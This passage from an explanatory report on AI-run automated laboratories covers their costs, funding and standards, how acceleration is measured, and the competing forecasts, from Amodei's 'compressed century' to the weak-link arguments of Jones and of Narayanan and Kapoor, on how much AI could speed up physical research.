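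Lila has the most money of the three. It had raised $550 million by October 2025, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Bloomberg Tax's *Lila Sciences Said in Talks for Funds at $8.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in June that it was seeking about $2 billion more. Fierce Biotech's *Flagship's Lila Sciences lands $235M to expand AI-powered autonomous research labs* lists plans for new facilities in Boston, San Francisco and London. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that will use Lila's robots to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, according to Newsroom America.

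Lila says its systems have driven "thousands of discoveries", but the number means little unless a discovery is defined. Its most specific claim is that it developed an experimental cancer treatment, which engineers immune cells inside the patient's body, for about 1% of what the leading effort cost. *Scientific American* points out that this is a company case study, not an independent benchmark. Lila has also won three first-phase Genesis awards with universities and national laboratories. One project would search more than 10 billion combinations of gases, electrolytes and operating conditions for ways to turn waste carbon into useful chemicals. These projects are still plans, because first-phase teams spend several months developing a concept before they can apply for a larger award.

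Lila Sciences does not seem to have settled what its laboratories are for. In *Powering American Science* (2026), the company argues that the bottleneck in science is now the speed of testing ideas. But its chief technology officer, Andrew Beam, told *Scientific American* that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. If Beam is right, a bigger laboratory will mostly produce better versions of things we already know how to look for.

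### What a valid experiment costs

The Innovative Genomics Institute in Berkeley uses an automated system to isolate microbes from the guts of cattle. *Scientific American* reports that the system cost $1 million and has a staff of two, an automation engineer and a microbiologist. Suppose a similar laboratory could do 100 runs a day if it never stopped, and had the following costs.

- The equipment lasts five years, so it costs $200,000 a year.
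- Maintenance and spare parts cost a tenth of the purchase price, or $100,000 a year.
- Each of the two employees costs $150,000 a year with overheads, or $300,000 together.
- Each run uses $10 of consumables, including waste disposal.

The first three add up to a fixed cost F of $600,000 a year. If the laboratory attempts N runs, spends c on consumables for each and gets valid results from a share v of them, then

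cost per valid experiment = (F + cN) / (vN).

A valid experiment is one that tested what it was supposed to test, even if the answer was no.

| Share of time running | Share of runs valid | Valid experiments a year | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 36,500 | $26 |
| 90% | 96% | 31,536 | $29 |
| 50% | 80% | 14,600 | $54 |
| 25% | 50% | about 4,560 | $152 |

The second row uses figures from real platforms. Liverpool's mobile robot worked for 172 of 192 hours, or 90%, and the A-Lab had a fault rate of about 4%. Together, these figures raise the cost by only $3. But the Liverpool run lasted eight days, and a year includes holidays, broken pumps and weeks when nobody has a campaign ready. If a failed part also stopped the laboratory for three months, the cost would rise from $29 to about $36.

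The A-Lab's fault rate is also an imperfect guide to validity. It may overstate the losses, because many of the faults only paused a machine without spoiling a sample, but it also leaves out unnoticed mistakes. A balance that drifted out of calibration for a month would invalidate a twelfth of the year's runs, about twice as many as a 4% failure rate would, and none of those runs would be recorded as faulty.

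Slow experiments raise the cost per sample far more than faults do. The A-Lab's 2,455 samples amount to about 1,640 a year. At that rate, a laboratory with the fixed costs assumed here would pay about $377 per sample before allowing for failures.

The cost of answering a question also depends on how many runs it takes. Adam used 96 wells to test one gene with one metabolite. If each well were a $29 run, that comparison would cost about $2,800 and provide only one piece of evidence about the gene.

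Most of the cost of an automated laboratory is fixed, so each run costs less when users share the equipment. A university department that needs 2,000 runs a year would pay $310 for each in its own laboratory, while Ginkgo's cloud laboratory charges from $39. With fixed costs of $600,000 a year and a further $10 per run, the department would have to do about 20,700 runs a year (600,000 / (39 − 10)) before owning the equipment became cheaper, and few departments have that much work of one kind. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the cloud laboratory, because $39 is its lowest price and complicated protocols cost more.

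### Why one laboratory is hard to copy

Most groups have so far built their own automated laboratories, though one might expect a successful design to spread quickly if the economics favour busy laboratories. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, blame narrow scope, reliance on hand-written rules and incompatible equipment.

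Part of the trouble is that each instrument needs connecting code, often because it has its own commands and file format. If five laboratories with different control programs each use the same twenty kinds of instrument, they need 5 × 20 = 100 connections. With a common standard, each program and each instrument needs only one, or 25 in total. But nobody gains much by adopting the standard first, which is one reason to want a government or a large buyer to require it.

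Even the Department of Energy has this problem with its own facilities. The facilities share a fast network, but Berkeley Lab notes that scientists have to use dozens of different login systems and interfaces. The department is spending $40 million on the American Science Cloud, which is meant to provide a common login and compatible services so that an AI agent could, for example, move data from an X-ray source to a supercomputer at another site.

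Compatible files would not be enough to make the protocols work in other laboratories. GPT-5's cheapest recipe worked far better in tubes than in plates, so a protocol that lists the ingredients but not the shape of the vessel could fail elsewhere for no obvious reason.

An automated laboratory also needs people for routine upkeep. At 100 runs a day, 20 millilitres of solvent per run becomes 730 litres of hazardous waste a year, which someone has to store legally and have removed. Someone also has to refill bottles, replace tips and filters, and notice when a supplier changes a reagent. Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a large shared facility needs more safety certifications than a small laboratory, but the small laboratory may struggle to install the equipment its certifications require.

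People who can keep automated laboratories running are scarce. According to Contrary Research, the startups and large technology companies are competing for the same small pool of researchers who understand both machine learning and experimental science. In the cost example, one engineer keeps $1 million of equipment working. A university that loses that engineer to Lila or Periodic may be unable to use the equipment.

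### Standards and cheaper equipment

Modular hardware has made some progress. Lee and colleagues distinguish two designs. Compact machines hold interchangeable pumps, heaters and sensors in one device. They are easier to install but usually suit only one kind of chemistry. In the other design, used in the A-Lab, robots carry samples between separate stations. New instruments can be added to these systems, but the software is more complicated and there are more ways to fail.

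Ginkgo's carts are perhaps the best commercial example of the second design. At a demonstration in February 2026, the company asked conference attendees to suggest experiments, and by the afternoon its laboratory was running dozens of them at once.

Academic groups have released cheaper tools. They include PyLabRobot, which lets one program control pipetting robots from different manufacturers, and Jubilee, an open-source machine that can swap its own tools. Canty and colleagues describe "frugal twins", which are simple copies of expensive systems. Groups can use these copies to develop and debug a workflow before sending it to a central facility, and students can learn on them.

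Cheap equipment may not save money if it measures badly. The uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so an instrument with twice the random error needs four times as many runs to reach the same precision. A frugal twin with that much error would save money only if each run cost less than a quarter as much, and extra runs would not correct a steady bias.

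These efforts have not produced a standard that most instruments follow. The US National Science Foundation is still trying to set rules for hardware, software, data collection and storage in a national system of cloud laboratories, according to *Scientific American*. Groups can share code and designs fairly easily, but moving a working laboratory from one site to another is still an engineering project.

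### Who gains from shared laboratories

Supporters hope that shared laboratories will do for experiments what public telescopes did for astronomy. A chemist at a small college could send a plan to a robot that the college could not afford. Canty and colleagues favour some mixture of central facilities and networks of smaller ones, and warn that leaving the technology to a few privileged sites would widen the gaps in funding and publication between laboratories. A central facility still has to choose whose experiments to run, and if it favours groups with a strong record of automated research, newcomers may never get the chance to build one.

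The Genesis Mission's consortium has more than $800 million in commitments from 40 organisations, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a guide by the consultancy Everglade. Members contribute computing power, AI usage or expertise and get access to shared data and facilities in return. This could open the national laboratories to more universities, but it may favour technology companies, which have far more computing to offer. The membership leans towards firms such as Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

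Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI systems run on, has invested in both Lila and Periodic, and is likely to sell computers to whichever laboratories succeed. *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's promise to put advanced AI in the hands of American scientists.

The data from a cloud laboratory may matter more than its robots. Suppose 100 groups each run 300 experiments at the same laboratory. Each group learns from its own 300, while an operator whose contracts allow it could train a model on all 30,000, including failures that the groups would not have published. That model would improve the operator's service, which would attract more customers and produce more data. Contrary Research lists this kind of compounding advantage among Periodic's main opportunities, and it is a good reason to invest in the company. It also gives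 a university good reason to check what its contract lets the operator do with its data.

Publishing the data would weaken the advantage but not remove it. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its model for predicting protein structures, on structures that scientists around the world had spent decades measuring and depositing in a public archive. DeepMind had the researchers and computers to make the most of them. Biologists everywhere benefited because the company released its predictions for free, which it had no obligation to do.

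Biohub, a research organisation in California, is trying to repeat the first part of that story with a $1.8 billion programme to create open data for AI models of biology. The money comes partly from Meta, Google DeepMind and the US government. In Constantin's *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, Biohub's Alex Rives concedes that "we have to have some incentive for commercial players". Governments that pay for laboratories could make a similar bargain by letting companies use the robots if they release their results, including failed runs, after a year or two. A company that wanted to keep its data secret could still pay the full cost of its own laboratory.

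## How much faster physical research could become

More laboratories would allow more experiments, but the speed of research also depends on how many experiments each result needs and how long the rest of the work takes. Researchers have mostly measured the number of experiments. Predictions of the overall speedup range from a modest improvement to a century of progress in a decade.

### Measuring the saving in experiments

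The usual measure is the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the self-driving laboratory needs. Suppose one recipe in a hundred is good enough. A chemist who picks recipes at random has an even chance of finding a good one within about 69 experiments, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If an algorithm typically finds one after 12, its acceleration factor is about 6.

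That is also the typical value in published work. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies and found factors from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. The factor tended to be higher when the algorithm had more settings to choose, because random search wastes most of its experiments when the design space is large.

The measured speedup depends heavily on the reference method and the target. In one study, researchers looked for the toughest version of a structure with four adjustable dimensions. They tested a grid of 600 designs three times each. Bayesian optimisation matched the best of these with 18 times fewer experiments. If the target is instead the best design that Bayesian optimisation found, the factor is 56.

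Most studies used random sampling as the reference, which is a weak comparison because no working chemist chooses recipes that way. Only 7 of the 33 factors in the review's table come from campaigns that the review classes as physical experiments. The others come from replaying stored results or querying a computer model. The highest factor, 100, comes from a simulated search for metal films.

Comparisons with people are rare and show smaller gains. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed 10, a speedup of about 1.3 times, the lowest in the review. Another study used stored results to compare an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher in the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions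 within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

An algorithm's advantage also shrinks over a long campaign. Adesiji and colleagues compared the best results from algorithms and random sampling after equal numbers of experiments. The gap peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 100 to 200 experiments for ten variables. After that, random sampling slowly catches up, because the order of the experiments matters less once they cover much of the design space.

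An acceleration factor measures how many fewer experiments a laboratory needs, not how fast its robots run them. The A-Lab reportedly runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a person, but that figure doesn't measure how many it needs. The two gains multiply, so a laboratory that ran experiments ten times as fast and needed a sixth as many would finish its search 60 times as fast.

Neither figure measures the time to a confirmed discovery. Benchmarks often leave out the work of building the laboratory and setting the limits of the design space, and Liverpool's eight-day catalyst search came after two years of setup. According to NC State, the chemical engineer Milad Abolhasani proposes reporting the efficiency of the search separately from other properties, such as precision and the amount of material used. Xu and colleagues reject comparing laboratories by any single acceleration factor,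 because a laboratory can run more experiments without producing better evidence for its claims.

### The bottleneck formula

To estimate the effect on a whole project, suppose that a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a 100-week project with 60 weeks of thinking and analysis and 40 weeks of physical work.

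| Change | Thinking and analysis, weeks | Physical work, weeks | Total, weeks | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Thinking and analysis 100 times faster | 0.6 | 40 | 40.6 | 2.5 |
| Thinking and analysis 1,000 times faster | 0.06 | 40 | 40.06 | 2.5 |
| Thinking and analysis 100 times faster, half the physical work 10 times faster | 0.6 | 22 | 22.6 | 4.4 |

Increasing the AI's speedup from 100 to 1,000 times saves less than four days, while speeding up half the physical work saves 18 weeks. However fast the AI becomes, the project can't be more than 1/(1 − p) = 2.5 times faster until the physical work changes too.

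The formula also shows how much time an acceleration factor saves. If 20 of the 40 weeks of physical work are a search, and an algorithm needs a sixth as many experiments, the search takes 3.3 weeks. With the faster thinking and analysis, the project then takes about 24 weeks, which is 4.2 times faster than before.

### What can run side by side

Extra machines shorten a project only if the experiments don't depend on each other. Suppose biologists are looking for the one broken step in a chain of 1,024 chemical reactions, a much longer version of the pathway problem that King's early robot solved. Each test takes five days and shows whether the fault lies before or after a chosen point.

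| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 10 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 5 |

A laboratory with one machine can find the fault by running ten tests in sequence, each halving the possibilities. With 31 machines, it can divide the chain into 32 sections, find the faulty section, and then test every point within it. With 1,023 machines, it can test every point at once. This is the fastest plan, but it uses about 100 times as many tests as the one-machine plan, and adding more machines cannot reduce the time below five days.

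This works because the biologists can list every useful test in advance, which researchers often can't do. A chemist has to make a compound before measuring it, and a drug company needs the results of a small trial before it can responsibly start a large one. Bayesian optimisation gets much of its advantage from using each result to choose the next experiment, so running hundreds of recipes at once loses some of that advantage.

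Better simulation can make some experiments unnecessary. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate materials would work. A laboratory that tests them all runs 100 experiments for each success. If a simulation rejects 900 candidates and keeps all 10 good ones, the laboratory needs only 10 experiments for each success. If the 900 rejected candidates include five of the good ones, the laboratory needs 20 experiments for each success and will miss those five unless it also tests some of the rejected candidates.

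Simulation saves the most time when it replaces a step that must finish before others can start. Replacing a hundred tests that would have run in parallel overnight may save one night, while reliably predicting that a drug will damage the liver could avoid a failed trial.

### The case for a compressed century

The best-known argument for rapid change is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The system has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and direct human staff.

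Amodei does not expect such a system to solve everything at once, because five things limit what extra intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Researchers have to wait for cells to grow, for example, and particle physicists have many clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

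Amodei still predicts that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as CRISPR gene editing or a new kind of microscope. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

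His main reason is that ingenuity seems to have been the limiting factor. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many of the projects were small and unfashionable. Some of the discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

These examples are suggestive, but hindsight makes them look stronger than they are. Bacteria have many odd features, and in the 1980s nobody knew which would prove useful, so even a cleverer scientist might have had to investigate hundreds of them. Researchers who make one great discovery also tend to get better laboratories and students, which makes a second discovery easier.

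Amodei's argument also requires most of the discoveries to be independent of each other. The bottleneck formula describes how long one project takes, but a field can make ten times as many discoveries a year by running ten times as many projects. Running more projects doesn't speed up a series of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. If each takes at least a year of experiments, the series can include at most ten discoveries in ten years. For this reason, he is very sceptical that AI could produce a century of progress in one year.

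One objection is that clinical trials are slow, but he argues that this is largely because most new drugs barely work. A trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he expects very effective drugs to take about a year. That would be hard for a disease like pulmonary fibrosis, where rentosertib's final trial alone treats each patient for a year. A trial with fewer patients would also be more likely to miss rare side effects.

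### Robots that build laboratories

Ten times as many projects would need many more laboratories. Researchers at Forethought, an institute in Oxford that studies the effects of AI, have examined what would happen if AI and robots could build more of themselves.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. AI systems could write better AI software, design better chips, or run the factories that make chips. Each would provide more or better AI to work on the next improvement. Their delays differ greatly, since a company can install new software in minutes but needs years to build a chip factory.

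A feedback loop speeds up only if each round of improvement is large enough to produce a bigger one. For software, 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the condition that doubling the research effort must at least double the quality of the algorithms. Estimates from past research leave some doubt about whether software meets this condition, but according to the article, it is likely enough to take seriously.

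Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that the case for self-improvement is even stronger in physical industry. One reason is that a second identical factory makes as much as the first, while repeating a discovery adds nothing. They describe a three-phase industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories, and eventually machines make products atom by atom. They discuss the possibility of the physical economy doubling every week.

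Forethought summarises a less extreme estimate by Damon Binder, a researcher with a doctorate in physics. Binder used tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free, and found that it could double roughly once a year, even with heavy regulation. If automated laboratories multiplied at that rate, 100 of them would become about 100,000 in ten years, compared with only 400 if they doubled every five years.

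For this loop to keep going, robots would have to do nearly all the work of making robots, including mining, construction and repairs. If people still had to do 1% of it, output could grow about a hundredfold before the economy ran out of workers. After that, output would grow no faster than the workforce and its productivity, but a hundredfold increase would still transform research.

Current robots still mishandle funnels and jam racks, and they are a long way from either outcome. Someone would also have to decide to spend the extra output on laboratories. Going from 100 laboratories to 100,000 could produce much more yeast, but each culture would take just as long to grow.

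### The case for slower change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Simply replacing steam engines with electric motors, for example, brought factory owners little benefit. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

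Laboratories may need a similar redesign. Most existing ones use instruments with incompatible software and follow protocols written for people to carry out by hand, so a better AI model alone doesn't make them autonomous. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, which would include most of medicine. Their historical comparison is weaker for new laboratories designed around robots, such as those Lila and Periodic are building.

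Some economists similarly argue that the tasks hardest to automate are weak links, which set the pace for everything else. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models the rate of progress as an average of how much gets done on every research task, with the slowest tasks counting most. An earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields suggests that in the typical field this average is roughly a harmonic mean. In that case, if a project has two equally important tasks and one becomes infinitely fast, progress only doubles.

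Speeding up one research task does not necessarily speed up the whole process by much. Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, writes that some calculations his computer does in a minute would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In drug design, AlphaFold greatly improved one important task but has not sped up the whole process much.

Jones assumes that researchers currently spend two-thirds of their budgets on labour. If AI became infinitely good at the tasks it performs but took over only a quarter of those that humans do now, progress would be 4 times faster. Progress would be 9 times faster if AI took over half of them, and 225 times faster if it took over nine-tenths.

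These figures are much higher than those from the bottleneck formula because Jones assumes that laboratories can move money to the tasks AI can't do. Suppose those tasks take up a fifteenth of the budget. If everything else becomes free, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 15. But the laboratory can then spend its whole budget on the remaining tasks and get 15 times as much of them done, which raises the speed-up to 15 × 15 = 225.

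That makes sense if the remaining task is interviewing patients, since the laboratory can hire more interviewers, but not if it is waiting for a culture to grow. The bottleneck formula is therefore better for estimating how long a single physical project will take, and Jones's model is better for estimating how much a whole field could do with a fixed budget. Jones expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software but perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work.

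Jones adds that slow progress in some areas also limits the wider economy. Even if AI made research on solar cells ten times faster, living standards would depend more on those slower areas. In many fields, ideas also seem to get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so an initial burst of progress may fade.

A more radical objection is that intelligence has diminishing returns. Noahpinion, an economics blog, discusses a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work hardly changes it. The same must be roughly true of choosing experiments. In the search for the best temperature, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials, so even an AI that guessed correctly the first time would have an acceleration factor of no more than 14. But that limit applies only to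 that search, and a more intelligent system might find a different material that doesn't need the search.

### What the two sides disagree about

Amodei responds to the weak-link argument by saying that a bottleneck need not be permanent. AI might develop a test on human cells to replace an animal experiment, or design an instrument that provides the missing data. The history of computers may also be a poor guide, because a computer that inverts matrices does one task, while the AI he describes would take part in nearly all research tasks. Jones's own model predicts a huge acceleration in that case.

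The sceptics can reply that removing a bottleneck is itself slow. For example, a cell test would need the same long validation as a surrogate marker before it could replace a trial. Jones notes that new tools also tend to create new work for people. Particle physicists have far more computing power than they once did, but people still do a large share of the important tasks.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of research will remain slow once AI can do the thinking at almost no cost, and less about how clever AI will become. In chemistry and materials science, where machines can already run most of the experiments in a search, it seems plausible that searches could become two to five times faster without a breakthrough in robotics. Making the whole of biology ten times faster would need many more laboratories and faster ways to confirm results, and neither exists yet. Still,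 modest gains could matter a great deal. Jones calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make living standards about 50 times higher after 150 years.

### Does discovery scale with the number of robots?

AI developers can predict fairly well how a language model will improve with more data and computing power, because they have fitted curves to many training runs. *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that scientific discovery might follow similar curves. Discovery would then depend on the number of AI and robot scientists and how capable they are. These machines could multiply quickly, unlike human researchers, and each discovery would help with the next. They could also work in places people can't easily reach, such as the deep ocean or Mars.

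This is a hypothesis, not a measured law, and Zhang and colleagues propose no equation. A simple version would be

D = k × Nᵃ,

where D is the number of confirmed discoveries a year, N is the number of laboratories, k depends on how capable they are, and a is the exponent to measure. If a is 1, doubling the laboratories doubles the discoveries. If a is 0.5, doubling the discoveries takes four times as many laboratories, perhaps because they repeat each other's work or run out of easy problems.

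Suppose 10 laboratories make 20 confirmed discoveries a year and 100 similar ones make 100. Ten times as many laboratories make five times as many discoveries, so the exponent a is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7. But counts this small vary enough by chance alone that the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. For 10,000 laboratories, that range gives a prediction of about 1,000 to 6,300 discoveries a year.

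A proper test would need groups of laboratories of different sizes working on equally difficult problems with the same AI model. To measure the effect of better AI, researchers would change the model and keep the equipment the same. They would have to count confirmed findings instead of experiments, and only once if several laboratories made the same finding. The study would also have to last long enough to show whether discoveries became rarer as the easy ones ran out.

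No existing laboratory network provides such data. Lila claims "thousands of discoveries" but does not define what counts as one, so its figure cannot fill the gap. A practical first step would be a narrow task with a clear measure of success, such as finding catalysts that pass a fixed test in a second laboratory. A law for catalysts might not apply to drugs, where the main delay comes after the discovery.

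### What past forecasts got wrong

The record of recent AI predictions gives some reason to take forecasts of rapid change seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts were also too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

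Forecasts were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median prediction for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, less than two years after the survey. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

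AI progress has been only somewhat slower than an aggressive scenario predicted. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July.

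Todd says some of his errors came from not knowing whether a recent acceleration would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but AI progress stayed on the new one. He also misread test scores. Early in a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be closer to a high one than it looks.

These mistakes were about software, which developers can test automatically and copy at almost no cost. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or total output by now. This fits the argument that AI can advance quickly while its physical and economic effects take longer, though it doesn't show how long the delay will be.

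Plans for physical laboratories have sometimes been too optimistic. In 2024 the Genesis robot scientist had 12 of its planned 1,000 bioreactors, so a forecaster who assumed that every prediction about AI was too cautious would have been badly wrong about Genesis.

Progress in software could still speed up physical research more than sceptics expect. A better coding agent can connect an instrument or recover from a dropped vial, tasks that used to need an engineer. The effect should show up first in how long laboratories run without help and how quickly they can install new instruments. The time from a prediction to its confirmation by another laboratory will probably fall more slowly, but it is a better test of whether research itself has sped up.
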